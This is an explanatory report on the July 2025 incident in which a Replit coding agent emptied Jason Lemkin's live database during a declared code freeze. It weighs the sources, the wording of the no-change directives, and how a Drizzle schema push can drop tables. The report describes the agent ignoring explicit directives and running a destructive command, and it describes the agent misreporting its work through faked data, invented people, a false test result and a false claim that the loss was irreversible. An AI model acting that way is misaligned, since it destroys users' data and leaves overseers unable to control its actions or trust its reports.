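# "Code freeze" instructions and the 2025 Replit production-database deletion

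## What happened to the SaaStr database in July 2025, and how do we know?

In July 2025 an AI coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur and investor, was building with it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which a software team makes no changes to its code or only approved ones. He had told the agent in writing to change nothing without his permission, but nothing in the system stopped it from making changes anyway. Lemkin's post about the loss drew almost 2.5 million views. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion two days after Lemkin made it public. By then Lemkin already had his data back.

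### The people and the system

Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for founders of software-as-a-service companies, which rent out software over the internet. He is also the lead seed-stage investor at SaaStr Fund, a venture capital firm in Palo Alto, California, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Replit is based in nearby Foster City. Masad started it in 2016 with his wife, the designer Haya Odeh, as a website where beginners could run code in a browser without installing anything, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. Its later product, Agent, builds an app from a description in ordinary language. Albergotti (2025), in *An AI coding company on how computers as we know it will*, reported that Agent had shifted the company's focus away from software developers and towards people who know very little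 about coding.

A coding agent is a language model that writes code and runs commands on a computer. It issues a command, receives the result and issues the next one, with little human input between steps. Building software by describing what you want and leaving the code to the model is called "vibe coding". Lemkin's agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to the technology news site The Stack.

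A database stores an app's records in tables, with one row per record. Its schema specifies each table's name, its columns, and the type of data in each column. The schema is separate from the records, so a table can lose all its rows and still have all its columns.

Software teams normally keep separate production and development databases. *Production Databases*, a page in Replit's current documentation, describes the production database as holding the live data behind a published app, and the development database as the place to experiment and build features. Mistakes in production are more serious because they affect real users rather than just test data.

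Lemkin's app used one database for both development and live data. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German technology site heise, reports that Replit was using the same database for preview, testing and production at the time. Replit's announcement of the later fix, reproduced by the aggregator PulseAugur, acknowledges that its apps had until then used a single database for development and live customer data. Developers could separate the two, but they had to configure this by hand, a Replit spokesperson told the security news site The Cyber Express (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025). Lemkin's team did not know that they needed to. In a later article discussing whether this was "our fault", SaaStr said it had never occurred to them that preview and development would share a database.

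### From the first posts to Masad's statement

Lemkin began posting about the project on X on 11 July and aimed to have a working app in 30 days, according to Gil's Gizmodo report, *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. In a 12 July blog post, he described building a prototype in a few hours. TechTarget counts 13 July as day 4 of the project, which puts day 1 on 10 July and day 9 on 18 July.

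Gil writes that by day 4 the agent was overwriting parts of the app unprompted and generating fake reports and fictitious people. Lemkin remained enthusiastic. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes a post in which he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used and calculated that he had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days.

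On 17 July, Lemkin complained that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day". He meant that it had covered up bugs with invented data and reports, and had misreported the result of a unit test (a small automatic check that a piece of code does what it should). heise adds that one of the agent's reports falsely showed almost every system working. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reports that Lemkin had the agent write an apology letter and send it to the Replit team, and then found half-truths in the letter too.

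On Friday 18 July, day nine, Lemkin came back to the project and found the data gone. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* has the fullest transcription of the screenshots he posted. In the earliest message, the agent reported that the database "appears empty" and suggested that something had cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. Lemkin then asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a "code and action freeze", and it said yes. When he asked about a rollback, the agent said the deletion was irreversible. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* reports that the agent, when asked, rated the severity of what it had done at 95 out of 100.

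The loss was discovered on 18 July. Several reports also give this as the date of the deletion, but the published screenshots and posts do not show when the records disappeared. In its earliest message, the agent placed the loss between two of Lemkin's sessions.

On 19 July Lemkin posted that the agent had been wrong about the rollback, which worked when he tried it. He went back to building the same day, with less enthusiasm. On 20 July he tried again to impose a freeze, and wrote that the agent broke it seconds after he had posted about how hard it was to enforce one. The Register also reports that he could not get a guarantee that the agent would run a unit test without deleting a database.

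Masad wrote on X that same day: "@Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database". He called this unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". He offered a refund, promised a postmortem (a written analysis of what went wrong) and said Replit had started automatically separating development and production databases. He also wrote that he had contacted Lemkin on the Friday morning, as soon as he saw the post. Lemkin replied publicly, "Mega improvements - love it!" On 22 July he explained that he was no fan of the company but would keep using the app because he knew it better than its rivals.

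The reports disagree about some of these dates, but the differences don't change the order of events. The Register dates the complaint about lying to 18 July, a day later than TechTarget and Athrappully do. Gil puts the deletion on day 8. Gil also dates Masad's apology to "Monday", which would be 21 July, but the post, as embedded by NDTV and in SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), is dated Sunday 20 July. Time zones could explain the one-day differences, though that is a guess. NDTV and The Cyber Express call the whole episode a 12-day experiment, which fits a count that runs to 21 July.

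### What was lost, and how it came back

Nearly every report puts the loss at records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. These figures come from the agent's own messages, which are a poor source. In the same messages, the agent wrongly said the data was permanently lost, and Lemkin had also caught it filling a 4,000-record database with fictional people. But SaaStr repeated both numbers in a later article, when it could check them against the restored database, so they are probably about right.

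It is less clear how much the loss mattered. The agent's messages described business operations as "completely down" and users as locked out. But according to heise, Lemkin said that the deleted data was real but the app was a demo, and that he had lost around 100 hours of work. That figure may overstate the loss, because SaaStr uses "100+" hours for the time spent building before the deletion, and a successful rollback would have saved much of that work. The Stack suggested that "production" was a rather grand word for a quickly built pet project.

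The agent said it had destroyed "months" of work, but the app was only nine days old. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* describes the executive records as months of SaaStr data curation, so perhaps the contacts were older than the app.

The recovery worked through checkpoints, saved states of a project to which a user can return. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide of the time, which stated that a rollback reverses database changes along with everything else. Lemkin could have found this out without asking the agent, and The Stack is fairly rude about his not having done so. (Anyone checking Replit's current documentation will find a different rule: a rollback now leaves the database alone unless the user chooses to include it.)

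Accounts differ on who restored the data. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database, then apologized* (Fortune), reports that Lemkin recovered it "manually", and Gil also credits Lemkin. SFist reports that Replit confirmed the data was restored from backup. The most direct evidence is Lemkin's post of 19 July, where he wrote that the built-in rollback worked after the agent had ruled it out. Masad's remark that Replit had backups and a one-click restore is consistent with that.

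### How good the record is

Masad's statement is the strongest piece of evidence because he ran the company whose systems had recorded the event and was admitting something that embarrassed it. His post establishes that the agent deleted data from the production database. It does not give the command, the number of records or the wording of Lemkin's instructions. His only comment on the freeze was that Replit had heard the "'code freeze' pain loud and clear", which acknowledges a complaint but does not confirm what Lemkin had forbidden.

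Everything more detailed comes from Lemkin. He wrote his dated posts as things happened, and they are good evidence of what he saw on his screen, though words such as "rogue" and "lied" are his interpretation. His screenshots preserve the agent's output, including the answers usually called its confession, which name the command and offer a reason for running it. A language model generated those answers after the event in response to pointed questions, so they are much weaker evidence than a log of executed commands would be. The same series of answers contained the false claim about the rollback. TechTarget's reporter cautiously described the images as "what appeared to be screenshots", and The Stack points out that Lemkin published neither his precise prompts nor the entire sequence of events.

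Lemkin told Nolan that, knowing what he now knew, he would not have relied on the agent when it told him it had deleted the database, and would have found that "it was wrong". He most likely meant that the agent was wrong about the loss being permanent, not about the deletion itself, since he needed a rollback to recover the records and Masad confirmed that data was gone.

SaaStr's later article is a weaker source than the posts. It uses "we" in most places and "his executive database" in others, so it is hard to tell how much of it is first-hand. It also links Lemkin's remark about "eleven" warnings in capitals to the code freeze, while The Register quotes that remark straight after his complaint about the fictional people. Lemkin's relations with Replit also changed. On 18 July he wrote that he would never trust Replit again, but later posts on SaaStr's site describe more than ten production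 apps built by vibe coding and a talk he gave at Replit, and one calls its author a "mass convert". An enthusiastic customer might well remember the incident more kindly.

The press coverage is extensive but adds little first-hand evidence. Most of it retells Lemkin's thread and Masad's reply, except for Nolan's exchange with Lemkin and the spokesperson's statement in The Cyber Express. The Register and Athrappully both published without a comment from Replit. Some of the coverage also contains errors. Gil's headline, NDTV and The Cyber Express all describe the agent as deleting a "codebase" or "code base", but it deleted data. Nolan's opening calls Lemkin a software engineer, though SaaStr's posts describe building apps without "a line of traditional code". The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records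 "permanent data loss", which the rollback of 19 July contradicts. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated.

Masad promised a postmortem that could settle the open questions, but Replit does not appear to have published one. The closest document is a Replit blog post of about 600 words from July 2025, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*. A summary of the post on Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, lists new safety features but gives no cause for the deletion.

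Masad did talk to Fast Company for an article headlined as the story of "what really happened". The Spanish university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces its opening paragraphs, which describe the app as a front end for a database of business contacts. According to them, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code and returned later to find the records erased, and Replit recovered the data. They present the episode less as a catastrophic software failure than as a warning that vibe coders may misjudge what these agents can do.

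## What exactly had the agent been told not to do?

The most complete wording of Lemkin's rule comes from a message the agent wrote after the loss, quoting two directives from a project file called replit.md: "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and "always show ALL proposed changes before implementing". In his own posts and questions, Lemkin also said that a code freeze was in force, and he sometimes called it a "code and action freeze". None of these wordings mentions databases, production or deletion. The deletion still broke the rule, because emptying a database is a change and running a command is an action, though the words "code freeze" alone would have left room for argument.

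### The wordings on record

In his 18 July post announcing the loss, which The Stack reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit had gone rogue "during a code freeze and shutdown". He did not explain "shutdown", which could mean that he had told the agent to stop work altogether or just that he had stopped for the day. The post shows that he considered a freeze to be in force, but he wrote it after the loss, and he did not publish the prompt in which he declared the freeze. The excerpt from Fast Company's account in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* puts only the word "freeze" in quotation marks and gives no more of the instruction.

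This was probably not Lemkin's first freeze. A comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quotes another of his posts and is preserved on the mirror site frontpage. In that post, he called the previous day the "biggest roller coaster yet" and recalled getting up early to return to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". That was likely the day he found the database empty. If so, he had already declared freezes and kept using Replit after the agent broke them.

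The phrase "code and action freeze" comes from a question Lemkin asked the agent after he knew the data was gone, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The agent's reply, as transcribed by PC Gamer, repeats the phrase almost word for word. Because the reply could simply echo the question, it isn't independent evidence that anyone used the phrase earlier. Lemkin may well have declared an "action" freeze before the loss, but the published exchange shows him using the word only afterwards.

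The two directives from replit.md appear in Hackaday's *Vibe coding goes wrong as AI wipes entire database* (2025), which quotes the agent admitting that it had violated them. Hackaday is not the most careful source, since it also wrongly reported that Lemkin had no way to roll back and had lost everything. But heise online paraphrases both directives from the same screenshots, and Tom's Hardware quotes the first in the same words.

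| Wording | Source | Whose words survive | Verb | Object | Exception | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "code freeze and shutdown" | Lemkin's post of 18 July, in The Stack | Lemkin's, after the loss | freeze, shut down | code; nothing given for "shutdown" | none given | none given |
| "code and action freeze" | Lemkin's question to the agent, in Tom's Hardware | Lemkin's, after the loss; the agent then repeated them | freeze | code and actions | permission, judging by the rest of the question | none given |
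| "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" | replit.md, in Hackaday | only the agent's quotation | change (as a noun) | none given, so any change | explicit permission | open-ended |
| "always show ALL proposed changes before implementing" | replit.md, in Hackaday | only the agent's quotation | show, implement | all proposed changes | none given | "always" |
| "always ask permission" | an instruction the agent did not locate, in PC Gamer | only the agent's paraphrase | ask | none given | none given | "always" |

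Taken literally, "Show ALL proposed changes" only required the agent to display each change before making it. An agent that displayed a destructive command and ran it a second later would have complied with it. The requirement to wait for an answer comes from "without explicit permission". Together, the two directives required the agent to propose a change and get Lemkin's approval before carrying it out.

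The agent's quotations may be unreliable, because it already had a poor record for accuracy and it gave the main directive in two versions. The version in a list that PC Gamer transcribes reads "NO MORE CHANGES without permission", omitting the word "explicit". The omission makes no difference here, because nobody claims that Lemkin gave permission of any kind. It could matter in another dispute, since a user who asks an agent to fix a failing test has arguably implied permission to change whatever is making it fail. Requiring "explicit" permission would rule out that argument.

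The quotations are probably accurate. Replit includes the contents of replit.md in the text it gives the model, so the agent could copy the directive directly. A language model can do that much more easily and reliably than it can explain why it ran a command hours or days earlier. In heise's account, the admission about replit.md also comes before the exchange about the "code and action freeze", so Lemkin's question about that freeze did not prompt it. Lemkin also published the screenshots himself as proof that the agent had ignored his orders, and he would have had good reason to complain if it had misquoted them.

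The agent's other names for the freeze deserve less weight. It wrote of a "protection freeze", according to Tom's Hardware, and of a "code lock", according to Athrappully. It also told Lemkin that he "had protection in place specifically to prevent this". To an engineer, a lock is a mechanism that blocks an operation, but Lemkin had only written instructions. The agent's remark that he had "documented multiple code freeze directives" is more believable because his own complaint also referred to freezes in the plural.

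### The eleven warnings in capitals

According to many accounts of the incident, Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. He did say something like this in a LinkedIn video, but it is much less clear what he had warned the agent about.

The Register describes the video as covering "other errors", including a 4,000-record database full of fictional people, and then quotes Lemkin: "I explicitly told it eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this." In that position, "this" most naturally means making up data. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) quotes the same video but introduces the remark with a sentence about the agent modifying code against instructions. There, Lemkin first says "I never asked to do this, and it did it on its own", and the eleven warnings follow as "DON'T DO IT". The wording differs, so either at least one outlet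 paraphrased inside quotation marks or the two quoted different moments.

SaaStr's later article lists "eleven separate warnings in ALL CAPS" under the heading of code freeze violations, and says the agent "continued making unauthorized code changes during active freeze periods".

The dates do not settle which weekend Lemkin meant when he said in the video that he had been vibe coding for 80 hours "last week" and that the agent had lied to him "all weekend". Cybernews first published its report on Monday 21 July, so the obvious weekend is 19–20 July, just after he discovered the loss. The weekend before that fits the hours badly. By TechTarget's count of days, the project was only four days old on Sunday 13 July, so 80 hours of work by then would mean 20 hours a day. But the fictional people had appeared by that earlier weekend, since Gil reports them by day four. Gil also writes that on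 day seven, before Lemkin found the database empty, the agent apologised for doing something it had "explicitly" been told not to do. So Lemkin was already issuing explicit prohibitions before the loss, and the agent was breaking them. In the video he may have been describing the whole project rather than one weekend.

The warnings were most likely about invented data. The Register describes that error immediately before the quotation, and "I never asked to do this" is a natural complaint about 4,000 made-up people. Unrequested code changes are a reasonable second guess. The full video might settle the question, but the two outlets quote only a few sentences from it. None of the three accounts supports the popular version, in which Lemkin warned the agent eleven times not to delete the database, and even SaaStr's article connects the warnings to code changes.

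### How the rule changed in retelling

*Oopsie Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data*, a newsletter piece from Leo's Lightbulbs, says the agent ignored eleven explicit "don't touch prod" commands. "Prod" is engineers' shorthand for production, and the quotation marks suggest that Lemkin typed those words. Audience Intelligence's *Twelve days into the experiment* says that on day nine he typed eleven times that the agent should make no more code changes, which combines details from the video with the code freeze. CPO Magazine reports that Lemkin said he told the agent at least a dozen times to freeze the code.

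More established outlets also made the rule more specific. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) describes the "code and action freeze" as a measure "intended to prevent any changes to production systems". A commenter on a forum post of an article by Vaughan-Nichols (2025) mentioned repeated all-caps instructions "not to make any changes to production code or data". Both descriptions are fair guesses at what Lemkin wanted, but in the posts and screenshots that the press quotes, he never writes "don't touch production" or "don't delete the database".

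The Register, by contrast, described his instructions as a ban on changing any code without permission. An agent that emptied a database without editing a file might not have broken that ban.

The differences matter to anyone who uses the case as evidence about how to word rules. In the retellings, Lemkin plainly and repeatedly forbade the exact action the agent then took. The rule in replit.md was more general. It forbade all changes, so the agent had to recognise that a particular command would make one.

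### What engineers mean by a code freeze

A team usually agrees on a code freeze to allow testing before a release or to get through a critical period, as Athrappully notes.

Engineers use several kinds of freeze, which differ in what stops. During a feature freeze, developers add nothing new but keep fixing bugs. The developers of the programming language Python, for instance, stop accepting new features for a version once its first beta is out. A code freeze also stops bug fixes, except those approved for serious bugs. During a deployment freeze, developers can keep writing code and adding it to the shared codebase, but nobody releases it to users. A change freeze, which comes from IT operations, is broader and stops all changes to the live systems, including their settings, servers and database structure. Retailers often declare one before Christmas, when a fault would cost them most.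 Companies use these terms loosely, so one may call a deployment freeze a code freeze.

Most freezes allow exceptions. For a software release, a release manager usually decides which late fixes are worth the risk. For a change freeze, the decision may belong to a committee, often called a change advisory board, with a faster procedure for emergencies. A developer who wants an exception explains the problem and the proposed fix, then waits for a decision. Lemkin's two directives describe much the same procedure, with Lemkin making the decision.

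Teams enforce a code freeze through software rather than relying on everyone to remember it. They keep their code in a repository, a shared store that records every version. In the software that hosts it, an administrator can require a named person's approval before anyone adds code to the main branch, the version from which the team makes its releases. The administrator can also make that branch read-only, so a developer who forgets the freeze and tries to change the code gets an error message. Lemkin had no such lock and relied on a language model to observe the freeze. SaaStr later concluded in an article that enforcing a true code freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture".

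### Did the freeze cover the database?

An ordinary code freeze does not stop a database from changing. A shop that freezes its code for December still takes orders, which add rows to its tables, and its customers still change their addresses and close their accounts. A developer told only "code freeze" therefore has no clear instruction about the data.

Whether a code freeze covers the structure of the database is less clear. Teams usually write schema changes as code and review them with everything else, so a freeze normally holds those up too. But someone with the right password can alter tables directly, without editing any files, and a locked branch would not prevent it. The command the agent named in its confession changes the database directly, so someone reading "code freeze" literally could argue that it left the code unchanged.

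I doubt many engineers would excuse a person who wiped a live database during a code freeze just because the source files were untouched. Still, "code" could be read literally to mean that the freeze covered only source files.

The word "action" in Lemkin's phrase clearly covers a deletion, because running a command is an action whatever the command affects. "Action freeze" is not a standard engineering term, and taken literally it would also forbid looking something up in a database. The closest term operations teams use is "change freeze".

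"NO MORE CHANGES" has the same effect because it names no object. It probably did not mean only changes to code, even in a file of instructions for a coding project, since the other directive refers to "ALL proposed changes" and the database was part of the same project as the app Lemkin was building. The agent also connected the directives to the database. In the later message that quotes them, it wrote that it understood he was not okay with "database changes without permission", though its account after the fact may not be reliable.

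Lemkin's reason for the freeze also favours the broad reading. SaaStr complained in its article that users "had no way to strategize and iterate on ideas" without risking changes to live code, and said a chat-only mode would have let the team keep asking the agent questions during "our imposed code freeze". So Lemkin wanted the agent to talk and do nothing else; he was not holding the code still for a release. Masad seems to have understood the complaint the same way, because he responded by promising a planning and chat mode.

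The evidence for the broad wording is weakened by the lack of a dated instruction from before the loss. Lemkin's "code and action freeze" comes from when he questioned the agent afterwards, and "NO MORE CHANGES" comes from the agent's quotation. But Lemkin and the agent that had just deleted his database gave compatible accounts of the rule, and Replit has not publicly disputed either.

### How replit.md works

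The directives were in replit.md, a file that Replit had only recently introduced. Replit's *July 4, 2025* (2025), a page of release notes, announced it under the heading "Custom Agent Instructions". Going by TechTarget's count of days, Lemkin started building six days later, and he found his data gone two weeks after the announcement. The release notes described the file as a place to define "your coding style, project preferences, and context", not as a safety feature.

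According to Replit's current documentation, the agent creates a text file called replit.md in the project's top-level folder and fills it with basic information about the project and recommended coding patterns. The user can edit the file. The agent reads it automatically when handling a request, and the file's contents become part of the context, the text the model works from when it produces its next output. A directive in replit.md therefore reaches the agent as text, just as a typed message does, and the file itself cannot block a command.

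According to the documentation, the agent may not fully process an extremely large file and does not automatically detect a copy in a subfolder. Replit also advises users to watch how well the agent follows their guidelines and to adjust the guidelines accordingly. That advice is sensible for coding style, where a lapse takes a few minutes to fix, but less reassuring for a rule meant to protect live data, because the user discovers that the agent has ignored the rule only after the damage is done.

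According to the documentation, the agent can also update replit.md as it learns more about the project. Lemkin may have typed his directives into the file himself, or he may have given the order in chat and the agent may have written it down. The agent called the text a "user directive", which fits either possibility. The prohibition would be Lemkin's in both cases, but the exact words might be the agent's.

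In *Replit.md fundamental issue*, a thread on Replit's user forum, the first poster complained that the agent "continually updates" replit.md and worried that its additions would pull the project away from the user's instructions. The poster wanted only users to be able to edit the file. Another contributor asked for a read-only file, and two reported that the agent forgot or overlooked what was in replit.md. One of them guessed that the platform could not fit the file into every prompt, but nobody from Replit confirmed this in the thread.

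One person there had better luck after telling the agent to read replit.md at the start of every new chat and putting a rule at the top of the file against editing it without permission. After a few weeks of heavy use, which had cost thousands of pounds, the agent had not edited the file once. The agent evidently does follow written rules some of the time, but these are a handful of anecdotes from people who chose to post, so they don't show how often.

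A second thread, *Replit agent has a serious flaw in over-riding instructions*, describes a rule very similar to Lemkin's. The user who started the thread began every prompt by asking the agent to discuss the work first and adding "Do not make any changes until I confirm". This had worked well until the agent changed the code anyway one day. A reply, evidently from someone at Replit, attributed part of the problem to a conflict with the company's own background instructions and suggested replit.md, which the company had "just launched", as a possible workaround. Lemkin's directives were in replit.md, the file Replit was recommending for such instructions. Another user in the thread had already tried it. He had written in replit.md that the agent should avoid a particular shortcut in the code that styles web pages, and had repeated the rule in a second file linked from the first. The agent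 kept using the shortcut, and he had to repeat the instruction in every new conversation.

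## Which command did the agent run, and how could it empty a database?

In its confession, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push`. On a typical Replit project, this command changes the tables in a database to match a description of them in the code. If the description leaves out a table or column, the command deletes that table or column and the data in it. The command could therefore have deleted all of Lemkin's records, but it is not certain that it did. The agent also wrote that the database already looked empty before it ran the command, and that the command found nothing to change, which would mean that this run deleted nothing.

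### What the command does

80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the passage most fully. The agent wrote that it ran the command because it "panicked" when it saw that "the database appeared empty", and that it expected the operation to be "safe" because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". Drizzle is a free toolkit that connects JavaScript and TypeScript programs to databases.

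npm is the standard tool for installing and running JavaScript packages. When someone types `npm run` and a name, npm looks the name up in a list called "scripts" in the project's package.json file and runs the command written beside it. Developers can put anything they like in that list, as an instructor for the course site Frontend Masters explains while adding some database scripts whose names begin with "db". So `db:push` is a nickname, and its meaning depends on the project.

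On a typical Replit project in JavaScript, `db:push` stands for `drizzle-kit push`, a command from Drizzle's companion tool. Developers elsewhere use the same script name. In *Issue*, a request for help with a crash, the terminal output shows a `db:push` script starting `drizzle-kit push`, which connects to a database in Postgres, the system Replit provided, and begins reading its schema. Neither Lemkin nor Replit has published the script from Lemkin's project, and not every Replit app used Drizzle. Neon, which hosted Replit's databases at the time, demonstrated the agent building an app with a Python toolkit instead. But Lemkin's agent mentioned Drizzle by name, so its `db:push` very probably ran Drizzle's schema push, though the script could have contained options that changed how the push behaved.

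Drizzle's documentation describes a push in four steps. The tool first reads the schema files in the code and takes a snapshot of the tables they describe. It then reads the schema of the actual database. Next, it compares the two and writes SQL statements (instructions for the database) to remove the differences. Finally, it runs those statements on the database.

When the code and the database differ, the tool always changes the database to match the code. By default it manages every table it finds, including those that other programs created. *Issue with Drizzle ORM and drizzle-kit push with Tembo Cloud PostgreSQL* describes a push that was about to drop two tables because they were not in the developer's schema file. The tables belonged to an extension that the hosting company had installed.

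A more cautious method is to have the tool write its statements to a file, called a migration, which someone can read before applying it. A push applies the statements without creating that file. Drizzle recommends push for rapid prototyping, and adds that dozens of teams and solo developers also use it for their production apps. Prisma, which makes a rival toolkit, describes such commands, including its own `prisma db push`, as intended for development, and warns that they will "blithely delete any data that no longer matches the schema".

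### A worked example

Suppose an app has two tables. `companies` has three rows, with columns for `id`, `name` and `website`. `executives` has four rows, with columns for `id`, `name` and `email`. The schema file describes both tables correctly until a coding agent, tidying up the code, removes the description of `executives` and the line for `website`. So far the data is untouched. Then the agent runs a schema push, and the tool produces two statements:

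```sql
DROP TABLE "executives" CASCADE;
ALTER TABLE "companies" DROP COLUMN "website";
```

The first statement deletes the `executives` table and its four rows. With `CASCADE`, Postgres also removes anything that depends on the table, such as a saved query built on it. The second statement leaves the three companies in place but erases their website addresses.

The `executives` table is now missing from the database, so a request for the list of executives produces an error. Suppose the agent sees the error, puts the table's description back in the code and pushes again. The tool creates the table with the right columns but no rows. It compares only the structure of the database, so it doesn't detect that the four executives' records are missing, and it has no copy of them to restore. If the agent pushes a third time, the tool prints "No changes detected".

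| Schema file | Statements from the push | What happens to the rows |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the database | None; prints "No changes detected" | All seven stay |
| Adds an optional `notes` column to `companies` | `ALTER TABLE "companies" ADD COLUMN "notes" text;` | All seven stay, with `notes` blank |
| Omits `executives` and `website` | The two statements above | Four go; three stay without their websites |
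| Restores `executives` after the drop | `CREATE TABLE "executives" (…);` | The table comes back empty |

The added column is harmless because existing rows can leave it blank. The example in Makerkit's *Database Migrations* produces the same kind of one-line statement. But Makerkit warns that adding a required column to a table with data will fail unless the developer supplies a default value. In *db push when adding notNull column with default() value*, a developer supplied a default but still got a data-loss warning for a table of nine rows, possibly because of a bug in the tool.

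A single push can also empty a table without dropping it. focused_morning (2023), a user asking for help with Drizzle, wanted to shorten a text column and make two columns required in a table of 48 records. Every record already met the new length limit, but the tool's only options were to cancel or to truncate the table, which deletes all its rows but keeps its columns.

Renaming a table is risky too. If `executives` is renamed `contacts` in the code, the tool finds one table missing from the code and another missing from the database. It has to prompt the user to say whether this is a rename, because otherwise it will drop `executives` and create an empty `contacts` table. Replit's current documentation describes a publishing process built on Drizzle Kit and warns users that they will lose the data if they don't confirm a rename when prompted.

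The agent gave a similar explanation for its claim that the loss was irreversible. According to PC Gamer, it told Lemkin that the command had dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones. One push could do that if the code had given the tables new names. If the names stayed the same, it would ordinarily take two pushes, as in the example, or some other command.

Nothing in the name `npm run db:push` suggests that the command can delete data. Programmers mostly know "push" from Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, where it sends new work to a shared store and normally removes nothing. A filter that searched the agent's commands for "delete" or "drop" would have missed it. Whether running the command counts as deleting under a written rule is a separate question.

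### When the tool asks first

Drizzle Kit warns about data loss in many cases. A copy of its Postgres code, in Supermodel Tools' *pgPush()*, shows how. If the comparison produces no statements, the tool prints "No changes detected" and runs nothing. Otherwise, it checks whether the statements would destroy data. If they would, it lists the losses under the heading "Found data-loss statements", prints "THIS ACTION WILL CAUSE DATA LOSS AND CANNOT BE REVERTED" in red and asks whether to continue, with "No, abort" as the first option.

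The check appears in Supermodel Tools' *pgSuggestions()*. Before dropping a table, the tool counts its rows and warns only if there are any. In the worked example, it would warn that the push is about to delete the `executives` table with four items. If the table were already empty, the tool would drop it without a confirmation prompt. For a column, the tool still counts every row in the table, so it would warn about dropping `website` even if no company had one.

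The `--force` option turns off the confirmation prompt. Drizzle's documentation defines it as a way to "auto-accept all data-loss statements". *npm drizzle-kit 0.23.0*, the release note that introduced it, specifies that it works only on the command line, so someone has to type it or include it in the script. If Lemkin's `db:push` script included `--force`, a push could have deleted every record without confirmation.

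With the verbose option, the tool prints its statements before running them but doesn't wait for an answer. Drizzle also documents a strict option, which makes the tool request approval even when it predicts no data loss. The current documentation lists an explain option that prints the planned SQL without applying it, which is almost exactly what Lemkin's directive to show proposed changes required.

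Some agents can answer a confirmation prompt by typing "yes", but others can't. In *Cursor cant deal with drizzle db:generate?*, a reply on the support forum for Cursor, an AI code editor, explains that its cloud agents use a terminal that cannot answer interactive questions. A push that needs confirmation would get stuck there. The public record doesn't show which kind of agent Replit's was in July 2025, and the quoted parts of the confession contain no mention of a warning or an answer to one. If the push did delete live records, either the force option was on or something answered the prompt.

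The warning might also explain why the agent wrongly said the loss was irreversible. Drizzle Kit has no way to reverse the loss, so it displays a warning that the loss "cannot be reverted." Lemkin later found that Replit's checkpoints could reverse it. An agent that had read the warning could easily have repeated it as a fact about the whole platform, though there is no evidence that the agent saw it.

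### Why it reached live data

Lemkin's preview, testing and production versions all used one database, so the agent already had access to the live one. Neon's demonstration shows the agent setting up the database itself after the user approves its plan. From then on, the agent worked with the same tables that would hold the app's live records.

Drizzle Kit connects to the database whose address is in its configuration file. Replit apps keep that address in a setting called `DATABASE_URL`, which now has different values for the workspace and the published app, according to Replit's current documentation. When both versions of an app shared a database, a push from the workspace changed the live tables immediately, even if the user didn't publish anything.

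Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a post on the company's blog, that using a single database made changes simpler but risked problems with deployments. A new column was available to the live app as soon as the agent created it, and a mistaken change took effect just as quickly. Drizzle's documentation shows how to keep separate configuration files for development and production, but these help only if there are two databases.

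Other users were in the same position. In *Development Database?*, a thread on Replit's forum, someone had noticed a new "Development Database" label above data that real users depended on, and could see no production database. A post there also described feeling "a bit nervous when the agent starts pushing changes" to a database with live data. Replit was then introducing separate development and production databases but had not yet moved existing apps to them.

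The agent later told Lemkin that this "wasn't just a development database", according to PC Gamer. Lemkin's project used the same database for development and for live records, so a routine change to its tables while the agent was building the app could destroy those records.

### Did the push come before or after the loss?

The agent's messages give an impossible order of events, with the data lost before the agent ran the command it blamed for the loss. In the earliest message, the agent reported that the database already appeared empty. Lemkin's first reaction, quoted by The Register, was that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database "between my last session and now". The agent then said it had run the push because the database appeared empty, and blamed the push for destroying the data.

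An earlier command may have emptied the database. The agent would then have found the tables empty, run a push that did nothing, and wrongly named that push as the cause. This would explain "No changes detected", because the tool prints that message when the tables match the code, whether or not they contain any rows. The earlier command could have been another push, since two pushes can leave exactly this result, or a test. Programmers often write tests that clear the tables before they start, and on a shared database that would delete live records. This is plausible, since Lemkin later could not get a guarantee against it. The agent's admission, as transcribed by 80 Level, also mentions running "database commands" in the plural. But nobody has identified an earlier command that did the damage.

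Alternatively, the records may still have been there when the agent thought they were gone. It wrote of "empty database queries", and a query can return nothing because it uses the wrong filter or table. The agent would then have pushed in response to this mistake, and the push would have deleted the records. This explanation fits the order of events the agent gave and is close to the version most of the press repeated. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company's Entire Database and Lies About it*, for example, describes the agent as seeing an empty database and assuming that a push would be safe.

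The message "No changes detected" is hard to reconcile with the false-alarm version. If the tool printed it during the push described in the confession, that push ran no statements and could not have deleted any rows. The agent might have been quoting output from an earlier push, but then something must have changed the schema file or the tables before the destructive push, which would also have needed the force option or an answer to the warning. The published code may differ slightly from the version in Lemkin's project, but it would be odd for a tool to report no changes and then delete every table.

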